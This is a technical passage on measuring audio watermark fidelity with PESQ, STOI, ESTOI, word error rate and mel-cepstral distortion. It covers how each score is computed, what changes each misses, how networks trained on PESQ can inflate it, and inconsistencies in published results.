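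The choice of software matters less than the version of PESQ it computes. Torcoli and colleagues measured an RMSE of 0.03 between scores from ITU's code and those from ludlows/PESQ, a popular Python package. That difference is usually negligible, but it matters when the scores being compared are only a few hundredths apart. The RMSE was 0.14 for torch-pesq, which developers can use in training. The pypesq package computes only the raw narrowband score. ITU's code accepts stereo files but interleaves the two channels and processes the result as one long mono signal.

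ITU no longer supports any version of PESQ. Torcoli and colleagues date its withdrawal to 2018, but according to ITU's page *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)*, ITU deleted all four PESQ recommendations on 5 January 2024. ITU refers users to P.863, known as POLQA, which handles a wider frequency range and several kinds of distortion that PESQ was not built for. Researchers have mostly stayed with PESQ, partly because its code is freely available. When Torcoli and colleagues searched Google Scholar for 2024, they found over 4,600 results for PESQ and little more than 100 for POLQA.

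### Changes that PESQ misses

Some of PESQ's corrections suit watermark testing well. For example, it ignores short delays, which listeners do not notice even though they lower the signal-to-noise ratio. The same corrections can hide audible changes. PESQ aligns each stretch of speech separately, so a watermark that lengthened the pauses between phrases might lower the score only slightly or not at all. It also partly evens out differences in tone, so a watermark that made a voice slightly duller could score better than it sounds.

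PESQ has a larger gap at high frequencies. ITU (2007) intends the wideband version mainly for audio between 50 and 7,000 Hz, and the program needs a sample rate of 16 kHz, so it receives nothing above 8 kHz. SilentCipher's 44.1 kHz version embeds its message up to about 11 kHz, so resampling the clip for PESQ removes the part of the watermark between 8 and 11 kHz. Narrowband PESQ misses much more, because it strongly attenuates everything above 3,100 Hz. The audiolabs code for pesqc2 accepts audio sampled at 8 kHz only in narrowband mode.

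Music is outside PESQ's original purpose. Rix, one of its designers, noted in 2004 that nobody had tested it extensively on non-speech signals, or on codecs such as MP3 and AAC. Rix's company then ran a listening test with the wideband version on eight recordings that included advertisements, films, sports and pop music. PESQ scores and listeners' ratings had a correlation of 0.952, about as high as for speech. This suggests that PESQ can remain accurate when there is some music in the background. The test provides little evidence about music alone, and none about the upper frequencies that make up much of the sound of instruments such as cymbals, because it used 16 kHz audio.

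Clips can also be too short for PESQ. Under the ITU's guidelines, the reference should contain at least 3.2 seconds of active speech, with half a second of silence recommended at each end. The software accepts shorter clips without a warning. A three-second sentence is too short even if the speaker never pauses, and a one-second WavMark segment is far too short. Many clips in standard test sets are too short as well. In VoiceBank-DEMAND, a common benchmark for removing noise from speech, only about 57 per cent of the noisy files met POLQA's requirements, which include at least three seconds of active speech.

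A PESQ score can rise when a recording becomes less like its reference. When Manocha and colleagues removed low frequencies, up to 250 Hz, from a test recording, its score rose from 2.54 to 2.84. Adding noise to both the reference and the test recording raised the score by up to 0.2. The same watermark may therefore score slightly better in noisy host recordings than in studio recordings.

### Systems trained on the score

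Developers can train a neural network directly on PESQ, using an approximation such as torch-pesq that provides a gradient. Training then rewards any change that raises the score, even if it doesn't improve the sound. *The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024) examines how much this can inflate PESQ scores in speech enhancement, which removes noise from speech.

Researchers trained the same speech-enhancement network with different objectives and tested it on VoiceBank-DEMAND. The noisy recordings had an average PESQ of 1.97. Training the network to minimise squared error raised this to 2.78. The "PESQetarian", trained only to maximise PESQ, reached 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art. But its output contained high-pitched artefacts, and its POLQA score was 1.46, compared with 3.11 for the noisy recordings. Ten audio experts rated ten clips from each system.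 They rated the squared-error network highest and the PESQetarian lowest, below the unprocessed noisy recordings.

Another network, trained to maximise PESQ and distortion at the same time, learned to begin each clip with an extremely loud click. De Oliveira and colleagues found that they could do the same without a network by replacing only the first sample of each noisy file with the value 666. This raised the average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, enough for fourth place on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

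The trick works because of the level alignment. The program estimates a clip's level from the sum of its squared samples. If ordinary samples lie between −1 and 1, one sample of 666 can have thousands of times the energy of all the others together. This distorts the level estimate for the whole clip, so the program greatly underestimates the disturbance. It also leaves out the click itself, because it fades each frame in and out, which multiplies the first sample by zero. De Oliveira and colleagues made torch-pesq almost immune to the trick by estimating the level from the 85th percentile of the squared samples, which a single click barely affects. But the PESQetarian exploited other weaknesses, which this change does not fix.

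PESQ scores can also be inflated without training a network. In a further experiment, the researchers adjusted the individual samples of six noisy clips to maximise torch-pesq's score, leaving the first and last few hundred samples unchanged to rule out the click. The torch-pesq score rose from 1.89 to 4.40 and the ordinary PESQ score from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. Most of the gain carried over to ordinary PESQ, so scoring with different PESQ software would expose only part of the inflation.

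Few developers train on PESQ alone. de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, tested the more usual practice of adding PESQ to other objectives. Twelve audio experts in a soundproof booth heard pairs of clips and chose the one that sounded better. For one enhancement system, the researchers compared three versions with different weights on PESQ. The PESQ and SI-SNR figures are for recordings similar to the training data, and the last column combines the listeners' choices on similar and dissimilar recordings:

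| Weight on PESQ in training | PESQ | SI-SNR | Strength in listeners' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 19.43 dB | 0.534 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 13.21 dB | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 | 7.70 dB | 0.095 |

The strengths come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a system's chance of winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of both systems' strengths. Under this model, listeners would prefer the version without PESQ to the high-PESQ version about 85 per cent of the time, although the version without PESQ scores 0.82 lower on PESQ. They would prefer it to the medium version only 59 per cent of the time. Those two versions were close on recordings similar to the training data, and the preference was clearer on dissimilar recordings.

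A second system, which learned from a neural network's predictions of PESQ, gave a milder result. Listeners again preferred the version trained without the PESQ objective, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). On dissimilar recordings, training for PESQ did not raise the PESQ score, which was 2.16 with the objective and 2.21 without it.

These experiments concern speech enhancement, whereas a watermark embedder starts from the host audio, which already has the highest possible score, so it cannot raise PESQ by exploiting the metric. But training with a PESQ objective would still steer it towards changes that PESQ does not penalize, such as sound above 8 kHz or slow changes in tone. Because the watermark must also be strong enough to survive attacks, the embedder would tend to put as much energy as possible into those changes. The likely result is a robust watermark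 that people can hear despite a PESQ near 4.64.

The PESQ score of an embedder trained on PESQ should therefore be treated as weak evidence of fidelity. Torcoli and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between PESQ and listeners' ratings in a test that included an enhancement system optimised for PESQ, compared with at least 0.73 in their other tests. The same caution applies to scoring an embedder with any other metric it was trained on.

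Papers on speech enhancement often report PESQ with three composite scores, CSIG, CBAK and COVL, which combine several measures. In the 2026 experiments, de Oliveira and colleagues found that PESQ accounted for 59, 69 and 91 per cent, respectively, of the variation in the linear formulas behind these scores. Because COVL depends so heavily on PESQ, high scores on both are little stronger evidence of quality than a high PESQ alone.

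### Conflicting results on neural codecs

PESQ scores have often agreed well with listeners' ratings for systems that were not trained on PESQ. Rix collected six tests of the wideband version, in which the scores and ratings had correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. These correlations are for averages over all clips that went through the same codec or network condition, and averaging cancels much of the error in individual scores. The codecs were also conventional.

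Neural codecs can produce speech that sounds natural without closely following the original waveform. *Speech Quality Factors for Traditional and Neural-Based Low Bit Rate Vocoders* (Jassim, Skoglund and colleagues, 2020) compared PESQ with the ratings of 100 listeners in each of two tests. For four traditional coders, PESQ scores rose and fell with the ratings. For four neural coders built on WaveNet and LPCNet, two networks that generate speech sample by sample, PESQ agreed poorly with the ratings. The results for POLQA and ViSQOL were similar.

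Differences in timing and pitch may be part of the cause. Speech from the WaveNet coder drifted slightly ahead of or behind the original, while speech from Speex, a traditional coder, stayed almost perfectly in time with it. Yet listeners rated WaveNet far above Speex. The neural coders also reproduced pitch less accurately, which apparently didn't bother listeners. A frame-by-frame comparison of two recordings counts such differences as damage. The number of words a speech recogniser got wrong was a better guide to listeners' ratings than PESQ.

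Five years later, Lanzendörfer and Grötschla reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (2025). They tested four neural codecs, including EnCodec and Descript Audio Codec, and two neural vocoders that rebuild speech from EnCodec's compressed data. Listeners rated every version of a clip from 0 to 100 against the original. PESQ's correlation with the ratings was 0.886 for clean speech and 0.903 for speech with background sound. Of the 19 metrics tested, only SCOREQ, a recent neural metric, did better on clean speech, and none did better on speech with background sound. The no-reference metrics DNSMOS and NISQA had correlations of 0.683 and 0.563 on clean speech and were close to useless with background sound.

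PESQ had not changed, so the difference must come from the audio or the tests. The 2020 coders generated speech from a coarse description of its spectrum and pitch. Five of the six systems in 2025 stayed close enough to the original waveform to reach an SNR of 5 to 11 dB on clean speech. The sixth, at 1 dB, had the lowest PESQ score, and listeners also rated it poorly. The 2025 study thus included little speech that sounds good but departs far from the reference, the kind for which PESQ was misleading in 2020. The 2020 evidence is also thin, because it is a plot with four points for the neural coders. The 2025 study had six systems and eleven clips of each type, but only 11 listeners for clean speech and 17 for speech with background sound.

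The 2025 result is more relevant to post-hoc watermarks because they change the waveform far less than any of these codecs do. The 2020 result is a reason for caution in tests where a vocoder regenerates the speech to embed or remove a watermark.

### Ranking watermarks near the ceiling

Even with a correlation of 0.9 across codecs, PESQ may not be able to rank watermarks that are almost inaudible. In Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's test, the average PESQ of the six systems on clean speech ranged from 1.82 to 3.90. Over a range that wide, a metric can have sizeable errors and still put most systems in roughly the right order. When watermarks score between 4.3 and 4.6, much smaller errors can change the order.

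A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true quality of a set of codecs varies with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and PESQ adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.34. The correlation is then

0.7 / √(0.7² + 0.34²) = 0.90

If a set of watermarks varies in true quality by only 0.05 points and the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.05 / √(0.05² + 0.34²), or 0.15, and PESQ's ranking would be little better than chance. The errors may well be smaller near the ceiling, because the curve is flatter there and identical files always get the same score. If they were a tenth as large, the correlation would be 0.83 and the ranking would be quite informative.

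How well PESQ ranks good watermarks depends on how large its errors are for nearly transparent audio, and none of these listening studies measured that. The closest evidence suggests that it ranks them poorly, but this is an inference.

Manocha and colleagues processed speech from an enhancement system in several ways until it was almost indistinguishable from another system's output. Two of the versions differed mainly in phase. Listeners rated them 4.14 and 4.19, but their PESQ scores were 2.32 and 3.16. The researchers caution against relying on PESQ gains of around 0.1, which papers sometimes report as improvements. Both PESQ scores are far below those of typical watermarked speech, for which the errors may be smaller.

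They also found that PESQ is less reliable when comparing different kinds of damage. Listeners judged a recording with white noise to be closer to the original than one with compression artefacts, but PESQ scored the noisy one lower, at 2.57 against 3.31. Watermarking systems change the audio in different ways, so PESQ is more reliable for comparing different strengths of the same watermark than for comparing different systems.

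Descript Audio Codec averaged a PESQ score of 3.90 on clean speech, 0.74 below the maximum, yet experienced listeners sometimes could not tell its output from the original. That 0.74 shortfall is more than four times the gap between the PESQ scores of AudioSeal and WavMark.

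## Scoring intelligibility with STOI

Speech can sound poor and still be easy to follow. PESQ predicts only how good it sounds, so papers on speech watermarks often add STOI to show that listeners could still make out the words. Taal, Hendriks and colleagues (2011) designed STOI for testing software that removes noise from speech, and described it in *An Algorithm for Intelligibility Prediction of Time–Frequency Weighted Noisy Speech*. Like PESQ, it compares the watermarked clip with its host, but it is much simpler, with no model of loudness or masking. It only checks whether the sound in each frequency band rises and falls at the same moments in both recordings.

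### How the score is computed

The program resamples both recordings to 10 kHz and cuts them into 25.6-millisecond frames, with a new frame starting every 12.8 milliseconds. It discards every frame of the host that is more than 40 dB quieter than the loudest one, because silence adds nothing to intelligibility, and removes the same frames from the watermarked clip.

STOI then groups the frequencies in each frame into 15 bands, each a third of an octave wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency). The strength of a band from frame to frame is its *envelope*. In speech, envelopes rise and fall with the syllables. STOI compares them in short overlapping segments because a few loud moments would dominate a comparison over the whole recording. Each segment lasts 30 frames, or 384 milliseconds. Taal and colleagues chose this length because changes slower than two or three per second matter little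 for intelligibility, and the segment is long enough to capture faster changes.

Two adjustments come first. The program scales the watermarked envelope to the same overall size as the host's, then caps each value at about 6.6 times the host's value in that frame. The cap limits how much one ruined frame can affect the score. If x is the host's envelope in band j over the segment ending at frame m, and y is the adjusted envelope of the watermarked clip, the score for that band and segment is:

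d(j, m) = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)² )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the 30 frames. The value d is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 1 for envelopes of the same shape and about 0 for unrelated ones. The STOI score is the plain average of d over all bands and segments.

Five frames are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the host's envelope is 1, 2, 6, 2, 4. Its average is 3, the deviations are −2, −1, 3, −1, 1, and their squares add up to 16. Noise fills in the quieter frames and turns the envelope into 3, 3, 6, 3, 5. The average is now 4, the deviations are −1, −1, 2, −1, 1, and their squares add up to 8. Multiplying the two sets of deviations frame by frame and adding gives 11, so d = 11/√(16 · 8) = 0.97. (Scaling does not change a correlation, and no value here reaches the cap.)

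| Envelope | Values | d |
|---|---|---|
| Host, doubled in amplitude | 2, 4, 12, 4, 8 | 1.00 |
| Host with noise in the quiet frames | 3, 3, 6, 3, 5 | 0.97 |
| Unrelated sound | 4, 2, 3, 4, 2 | −0.38 |

STOI treats each band separately. *An Algorithm for Predicting the Intelligibility of Speech Masked by Modulated Noise Maskers* (Jensen and Taal, 2016) introduced an extended version, ESTOI, which also accounts for how the bands relate to one another. Ruhr University Bochum's Python implementation, *stoi.py*, computes ESTOI by standardising each band over the segment, then standardising each frame across the 15 bands, and averaging how well the resulting frames match. ESTOI has no cap. Jensen and Taal designed it to handle a wider range of sounds, including speech in noise that rises and falls. STOI and ESTOI scores are not interchangeable, so researchers should report which one they used.

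### What a high score means

Taal and colleagues tested STOI against three experiments in which people listened to noisy or processed speech and reported the words they heard. The correlation between predicted and actual intelligibility was above 0.9 in each. But a STOI score is not the proportion of words that listeners would understand. At the same STOI, listeners understood slightly fewer words of the English test sentences than of the Danish ones, which used a small fixed vocabulary.

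Intelligible speech can sound very strange. For some of the test recordings, the researchers switched essentially pure noise on and off in each frequency band to follow the speech. At the best settings, listeners understood almost every word, as STOI correctly predicted, but the result sounded artificial. A watermark has to meet a much stricter standard than intelligibility.

A moderately low STOI score may not matter to listeners. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes a watermark for phone calls with a STOI of 0.922, which is low for a watermark. Eight people heard marked and unmarked sentences in random order and rated their intelligibility about the same. But the panel was small and listened in quiet rooms, where clear speech can be damaged a lot before anyone misses a word.

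### Crowding near 1

Most watermarks score too close to 1 for STOI to rank them. STOI is based on the correlation between the original and watermarked envelopes. If the watermark adds an error unrelated to the original envelope, this correlation is 1/√(1 + r²), where r is the size of the error relative to the envelope's variation. Doubling the error from 5 to 10 per cent lowers the correlation only from 0.999 to 0.995, and an error of 20 per cent still gives 0.981.

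In Fernandez's comparison, AudioSeal and WavMark both had an STOI score of 0.997. Listeners rated them 77 and 72 out of 100, and the unmarked originals 80, but the margins of error were six or seven points, so the listening test did not clearly separate the two systems. *XAttnMark* (2025) reports STOI scores of 0.990 for AudioSeal and 0.985 for WavMark. WavMark's score differs by 0.012 between the two papers, which is more than the difference between the two systems in either paper. The new system in *XAttnMark* has a perfect STOI score of 1.000, but its ViSQOL score is lower than AudioSeal's and WavMark's.

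STOI may be more useful for spotting heavier changes. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) reports that two generative watermarks, VoiceMark and WMCodec, did worse than its own system on fidelity measures, including STOI. VoiceMark also differed most from the original in a listening test. A STOI score clearly below those of other watermarks is a good reason to listen to the clips and check the words.

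### Changes that STOI misses

STOI does not measure frequencies above about 4.3 kHz. Taal and colleagues give this figure as the centre of the highest band, but the formula in the code of SpeechBrain, a speech-processing toolkit, makes it the band's upper edge and puts the centre at 3.8 kHz. STOI therefore misses almost half the frequency range of a clip sampled at 16 kHz, and about four-fifths of the range of one sampled at 44.1 kHz. A watermark could add an annoying whistle at 6 kHz and still score 1.

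This may matter for WavMark, because *Multi-bit Audio Watermarking* (2025) concludes from filtering tests that WavMark tends to put its mark in the high frequencies. However, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *KeyBound*, found that WavMark decoded perfectly after a filter that weakens everything above 4 kHz. Either enough of the mark lies below 4 kHz, or the filter was too gentle to remove the part above it.

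STOI also misses faint hiss between words, because the program discards frames where the host is nearly silent. A watermark is often easiest to hear in these pauses. PESQ counts such hiss almost in full, so the two metrics complement each other here.

STOI also misses steady changes in tone. It correlates each band only with the same band in the original clip, so making the upper bands 10 dB quieter throughout would make a voice duller but hardly change the score. An overall change in volume has no effect on the score.

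Fine phase has little effect on STOI either. Zhu and colleagues passed watermarked speech through BigVGAN, a neural vocoder that generates a new phase. The SI-SNR fell to −2.7 dB, so the difference from the host had nearly twice the power of the speech, but STOI was still 0.98. This insensitivity is often useful because many phase changes are inaudible, but STOI cannot show whether a particular change is audible.

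Unlike PESQ, STOI does not align the two recordings before comparing them frame by frame. If the watermarking software delays the clip by tens of milliseconds, the score can fall even though the speech is undamaged, so testers should align the clips before computing STOI.

The lack of a masking model limits STOI further. Kolbæk, Tan and Jensen (2018), in *On the Relationship Between Short-Time Objective Intelligibility...*, showed that under fairly general conditions, noise-removal software that minimises the squared error in spectral magnitudes is also nearly optimal for STOI. Among good watermarks, STOI therefore probably adds little to a simple comparison of magnitudes below 4.3 kHz.

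### An unexplained score for Timbre

Zhu and colleagues' main subject is KeyBound, a watermark for speech whose payload can only be read with a secret key. They compared its fidelity with that of three older systems, at one of several strengths they tried:

| System | PESQ | STOI | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavMark | 4.18 | 0.993 | 37.4 dB |
| Timbre | 3.55 | 0.715 | 27.7 dB |
| AudioSeal | 3.44 | 0.968 | 18.2 dB |
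| KeyBound | 3.03 | 0.981 | 24.6 dB |

Timbre sounds better than KeyBound as measured by PESQ, but it does far more damage to intelligibility as measured by STOI. Zhu and colleagues point out this reversal but do not explain it.

The clips were one second long (1.1 seconds for WavMark), far below the recommended minimum for PESQ. One-second clips are common in this field, and Liu and colleagues use them too, whereas Taal and colleagues joined 30 sentences for each condition they scored. At 10 kHz, one second yields about 77 frames. If fewer than 30 remain after silent frames are removed, *stoi.py* prints a warning and returns 0.00001. If this happened to 28 per cent of the clips, it would lower an average of 0.99 to 0.715.

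But the program uses only the host to detect silence, and every system had the same 300 hosts, so the same clips should fail for every system. KeyBound's average of 0.981 allows at most five failures, even if every other clip scored 1. Short clips therefore cannot explain Timbre's score, unless the test code cut the clips differently for Timbre.

Timbre also ran at 22.05 kHz, and the other systems at 16 kHz. Ordinary resampling has little effect on STOI scores. According to the PyPI page for the Python package pystoi, its scores match those of the original Matlab code to within 0.001, and the remaining difference comes from resampling. Labelling both files with the wrong sample rate would shift the frequency bands, but the program would still compare matching moments of speech. If only one file had the wrong rate, the two would become misaligned in time, and the SNR should have dropped sharply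 as well.

The STOI score of 0.715 is hard to believe given the SNR of 27.7 dB. By the formula for unrelated errors, the score corresponds to an envelope error about as large as the envelope's own variation, yet the watermark has only about 1/590 of the power of the speech. Both figures could be right if the watermark fell mainly in bands or moments where the speech was very weak, since STOI weights all bands equally. Zhu and colleagues do not report where Timbre's watermark falls.

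Another possibility is a timing error, since a delay would lower STOI and leave PESQ largely intact. A delay would also ruin the SNR, unless the researchers aligned the clips for that measure only. They aligned clips before computing SI-SNR in their vocoder tests, but do not mention doing so here.

The paper is inconsistent in other places too. It describes KeyBound as the most intelligible of the systems, although WavMark's STOI is higher, and it gives AudioSeal's SNR as 18.2 dB in one place and 0.9 dB in another. Until someone repeats the measurement, Timbre's STOI of 0.715 is weak evidence that it harms intelligibility. Scores for individual clips would help identify the cause of the low value. A mixture of scores near 0 and near 1 would suggest a software failure, while scores around 0.7 throughout would suggest misalignment or real damage in some frequency bands.

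### Clean speech with the wrong sounds

Noise makes words harder to hear. A generative model can instead replace a sound with another that is equally clear, turning "fifteen" into "fifty". Listeners who do not know the original may not notice.

Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*, found a striking case in URGENT 2025, a competition for systems that repair damaged speech. Online listeners rated recordings in English, German, Chinese and Japanese without hearing the originals. The researchers also measured *phone similarity*, which compares the sequences of speech sounds in the repaired and clean recordings and is 1 when they are identical. The table shows four entries, with averages over the four languages:

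| Recording | Listeners' rating (1–5) | NISQA | ESTOI | Phone similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed noisy speech | 1.91 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Model 1, not generative | 3.12 | 3.23 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Model 3, partly generative | 3.39 | 3.24 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Model 13, generative | 3.34 | 3.79 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Listeners rated model 13 almost as highly as the best system, and in English they rated it highest. It also had the best scores on DNSMOS and NISQA, which, like the listeners' ratings, were made without a reference. But its ESTOI and phone similarity were the lowest of any competing system the researchers list. The researchers heard many invented sounds in its English and German output. They recommend reporting an intelligibility or phone-similarity score alongside ratings like these, and using native listeners for generative systems.

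ESTOI may overstate the problem. Model 13 scores below the unprocessed noisy speech on ESTOI but above it on phone similarity. A generative model can produce the right sounds with slightly different timing or emphasis, which lowers ESTOI without changing any words.

A clip can also have a good ESTOI score and contain a serious error. One wrong word lasting 0.3 seconds affects about 3 per cent of a ten-second clip, so it barely changes the average, but it makes the clip useless if the word is an amount of money.

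### When to count word errors

The *word error rate* directly measures how accurately a speech recogniser transcribes the watermarked clip. The tester counts the words the recogniser got wrong, left out or added, then divides by the number of words in the correct text. If the recogniser hears "fifty" instead of "fifteen" in "please send fifteen pounds to the account ending in nine", the rate is one in ten, or 10 per cent.

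For ordinary noise, STOI and word errors often move together. *End-to-End Waveform Utterance Enhancement...* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) cites two studies in which improvements in STOI tracked improvements in speech recognition better than other scores such as PESQ did. A quiet additive watermark with a STOI of 0.99 is unlikely to change any words, so counting word errors is just an easy precaution. The count becomes essential when a neural network regenerates the speech, as happens with many in-generation watermarks and with attacks that pass a clip through a vocoder or a low-bitrate neural codec.

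Yi and Kim (2026) show in *From Hallucination to Articulation* that quality scores can mislead in such cases. They trained four versions of a codec that compresses speech to 187.5 bits per second, a rate so low that the codec can invent sounds. The version with the best PESQ (1.42) had the most word errors, 11.2 per cent according to the recogniser wav2vec 2.0. A version trained to preserve the recognised words had a PESQ of 1.35 and an error rate of 4.6 per cent. Eighteen English speakers also judged that its speech matched the text best. The PESQ differences are too small to mean much, but a tester who relied on them would have chosen the least intelligible version.

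The error rate also depends on the recogniser. Whisper's transcript had only 3.3 per cent errors, compared with 11.2 per cent for wav2vec 2.0 on the same version. Whisper may have predicted some damaged words from their context. Yi and Kim used both recognisers because one of the codecs was trained using a small Whisper model, which could have given that codec an unfair advantage.

Recognisers also make mistakes on clean speech. On the original recordings, wav2vec 2.0 had an error rate of 1.7 per cent and Whisper had a rate of 0.95 per cent. Testers should therefore transcribe the host with the same software and report both rates. If no script exists, they can treat the host's transcript as correct, though it will include the recogniser's mistakes. Whole sentences work better than one-second clips, which contain only a few words and often cut one in half.

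*SSTMark* (2026) describes a watermark that embeds its mark by replacing words with synonyms. Comparing the watermarked speech with the original text would count those synonyms as errors. A tester should instead compare the speech with the altered text to find mispronounced or missing words, and separately check whether the altered text keeps the original meaning. Allowing looser synonyms tends to make this watermark stronger but moves the wording further from the original.

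## Scoring spectral change with MCD, and choosing other distance measures

STOI measures whether each frequency band gets louder and quieter at the same moments as in the original. Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD) compares the shape of the spectrum one frame at a time, and identical files score 0. A watermark that made a voice duller throughout would hardly change STOI but would raise MCD in every frame. MCD comes from speech synthesis, where researchers use it to measure how far a synthetic voice is from a recording of the same words.

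### From waveform to coefficients

The program cuts both recordings into short frames. *More than Words* (2021), which describes a speech generator, uses 25-millisecond frames that start 10 milliseconds apart. For each frame, the program adds up the power in each of perhaps 80 bands spaced along the mel scale and takes the logarithm, which gives one number per band.

This row has a coarse shape and a fine ripple. The coarse shape depends mainly on the position of the tongue and lips, and it distinguishes one vowel from another. The ripple comes from the pitch of the voice, because a voiced sound has most of its energy at multiples of the pitch. To separate the two, the program describes the row as a sum of cosine waves:

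cₖ = (1/N) Σ Lₙ cos(πk(n − ½)/N)

Here Lₙ is the natural logarithm of the power in band n, and N is the number of bands. The first coefficient, c₀, is the average level. c₁ measures the difference between low and high frequencies, c₂ measures the difference between the two ends of the spectrum and the middle, and later coefficients describe increasingly fine patterns. Many programs keep the 13 coefficients after c₀ and discard the rest, which smooths the spectrum.

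If c comes from the host and c′ from the watermarked clip, the distortion in one frame is:

MCD = (10/ln 10) · √( 2 · Σ (cₖ − c′ₖ)² )

The score is the average over all frames, and the constants put it in decibels. With coefficients scaled as above, a frame's MCD is the root-mean-square difference between the two smoothed spectra, after removing any difference in overall level.

For example, suppose there are only four bands and a watermark raises the top one by 1 dB. The coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ change by −0.053, 0.041 and −0.022. Their squares add up to 0.00497, so the MCD is 4.343 · √0.00995, or 0.43 dB. We can also calculate this directly from the levels, which change by 0, 0, 0 and 1 dB. The average change is 0.25 dB, and the root-mean-square deviation from it is 0.43 dB. If the watermark had raised all four bands by 1 dB, the MCD would be 0.

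### One name, several formulas

Published MCD scores use different versions of this formula. *Towards End-to-End Prosody Transfer for Expressive Speech Synthesis with Tacotron* (Skerry-Ryan, Battenberg and colleagues, 2018), *Effective Use of Variational Embedding Capacity in Expressive End-to-End Speech Synthesis* (2019) and *More than Words* leave out both 10/ln 10 and the 2 under the root, which together multiply the score by 6.14. *Fast DCTTS* (2021) drops only 10/ln 10. *From Spikes to Speech* (2025), on simulating cochlear implants, keeps both constants. *Emotion Intensity and its Control for Emotional Voice Conversion* (2022) also keeps both, but then divides by the number of coefficients.

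*Textual Echo Cancellation* (Ding, Jia and colleagues, 2020) prints an MCD formula that sums over frames instead of averaging them. Its scores for processed speech, from 5 to 13, still look like averages, because a sum that small over hundreds of frames would mean almost no difference in any of them. The printed formula probably omits the division by the number of frames.

The table shows what each version would report for a three-second clip of 300 frames in which √Σ(cₖ − c′ₖ)² is 0.1 in every frame:

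| Version of MCD | Reported score |
|---|---|
| No constants | 0.10 |
| Factor 2 only | 0.14 |
| Both constants | 0.61 dB |
| Both constants, divided by 13 coefficients | 0.05 dB |
| Both constants, summed over frames | 184 dB |

Multiplying by 6.14 does not always make two papers comparable, because their coefficients can have different scales. A common version of the cosine transform preserves the sum of squares, which makes every coefficient after c₀ larger by a factor of √(2N), or 12.6 with N = 80 bands. A similar difference in scale probably explains the scores in Skerry-Ryan and colleagues, which run from 7 to 12 without the 6.14 factor. Including it would put two readings of the same sentence 43 to 76 dB apart in spectral shape, which is hardly possible.

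The averaging can differ too. *EEG-to-Voice Decoding of Spoken and Imagined speech Using Non-Invasive EEG* (2025), which reconstructs speech from brain signals, averages the squared distances before taking the root. This gives bad frames more weight. If nine frames are perfect and the tenth has a distance of 1, the usual average is 0.61 dB and this version gives 1.94 dB. This version may be better for watermarks that cause occasional bursts of noise. The paper also uses 24 coefficients and takes its spectrum from WORLD, a speech-analysis program that smooths out the pitch ripple beforehand.

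A tester who doesn't know which version a program computes can find out with a filter. In a clip sampled at 16 kHz, half of the mel scale lies above about 1,770 Hz. If everything above that frequency is made 1 dB louder, the average change across the mel scale is 0.5 dB, and each half differs from that average by 0.5 dB. A program that works in decibels should therefore return about 0.5. Whatever the result, only scores from the same program with the same settings are safe to compare.

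### Changes that MCD misses

MCD uses the power in each band and ignores phase. Turning a waveform upside down leaves the score at 0, which is reasonable because a listener would not hear the difference. Ding and colleagues chose MCD over PESQ partly because a neural vocoder can produce a very different waveform for the same words. But a watermark could also change the phase in ways people hear, and MCD would measure those changes only as far as they altered the power in a frame.

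Discarding the later coefficients removes most of the detail about pitch. With 13 coefficients and a 16 kHz clip, one cycle of the finest spectral pattern they can capture is about 330 Hz wide at the bottom of the spectrum and wider further up. The harmonics of a 120 Hz voice are 120 Hz apart, too close together to show. With 24 coefficients the width falls to about 160 Hz, so the harmonics of higher voices begin to show. Skerry-Ryan and colleagues point out this dependence on the number of coefficients and measure pitch separately, as the share of voiced frames in which it is off by more than 20 per cent, or over three semitones. A watermark could put a voice audibly out of tune and still pass this test, so watermark testers need a stricter limit.

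Most versions also skip c₀, so they ignore changes in loudness. SI-SNR ignores only a constant change in volume, but MCD could stay near 0 even if a watermark made the volume flutter from frame to frame.

MCD can also miss timing errors. Synthetic speech rarely has the same rhythm as the recording it imitates, so many programs first apply *dynamic time warping*, which stretches and squeezes the two sequences of frames until they match as closely as possible. A voice that lingers on one vowel may then be penalized very little. *Emotion Intensity and its Control for Emotional Voice Conversion* therefore reports the difference in duration separately, and *Effective Use of Variational Embedding Capacity in Expressive End-to-End Speech Synthesis* adds a penalty for warping. A post-hoc watermark normally leaves the frames where they were, so warping has nothing to correct and can only lower the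 measured distortion. Testers should switch it off and remove any constant delay instead.

### The effect of silence

The logarithm makes MCD very sensitive to added noise in quiet passages. Suppose a watermark adds the same faint noise to two bands. The level rises by 0.0004 dB in a band where the host has 10,000 times the power of the noise, but by 3 dB in a band where the two have equal power, even if both are inaudible.

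Honarmandi Shandiz and Tóth (2021), in *Voice Activity Detection for Ultrasound-based Silent Speech Interfaces using Convolutional Neural Networks*, show how much silence can affect MCD. They turned recordings into spectrograms and rebuilt the sound with WaveGlow, a neural vocoder. With the silence trimmed off, the average MCD was 1.55. Keeping 180 milliseconds of silence at both ends raised it to 2.03, and longer silences raised it further. When they trimmed that version and put it through the vocoder again, the score was 1.34.

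The 1.34 should have matched the 1.55. The researchers suspect that WaveGlow is sensitive to the length of the silence and the position of the frames, so the metric does not explain the whole spread. Still, the trimming method changed the score by more than the MCD of some watermarks. Honarmandi Shandiz and Tóth say that most papers do not clearly describe this step.

Generated speech can also contain pauses of exact zeros, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Programs avoid this by adding a small constant to every value, so the score in these pauses depends partly on the constant. For watermarks, it makes sense to report MCD separately for active speech and for pauses, because a combined average mixes changes in tone with hiss.

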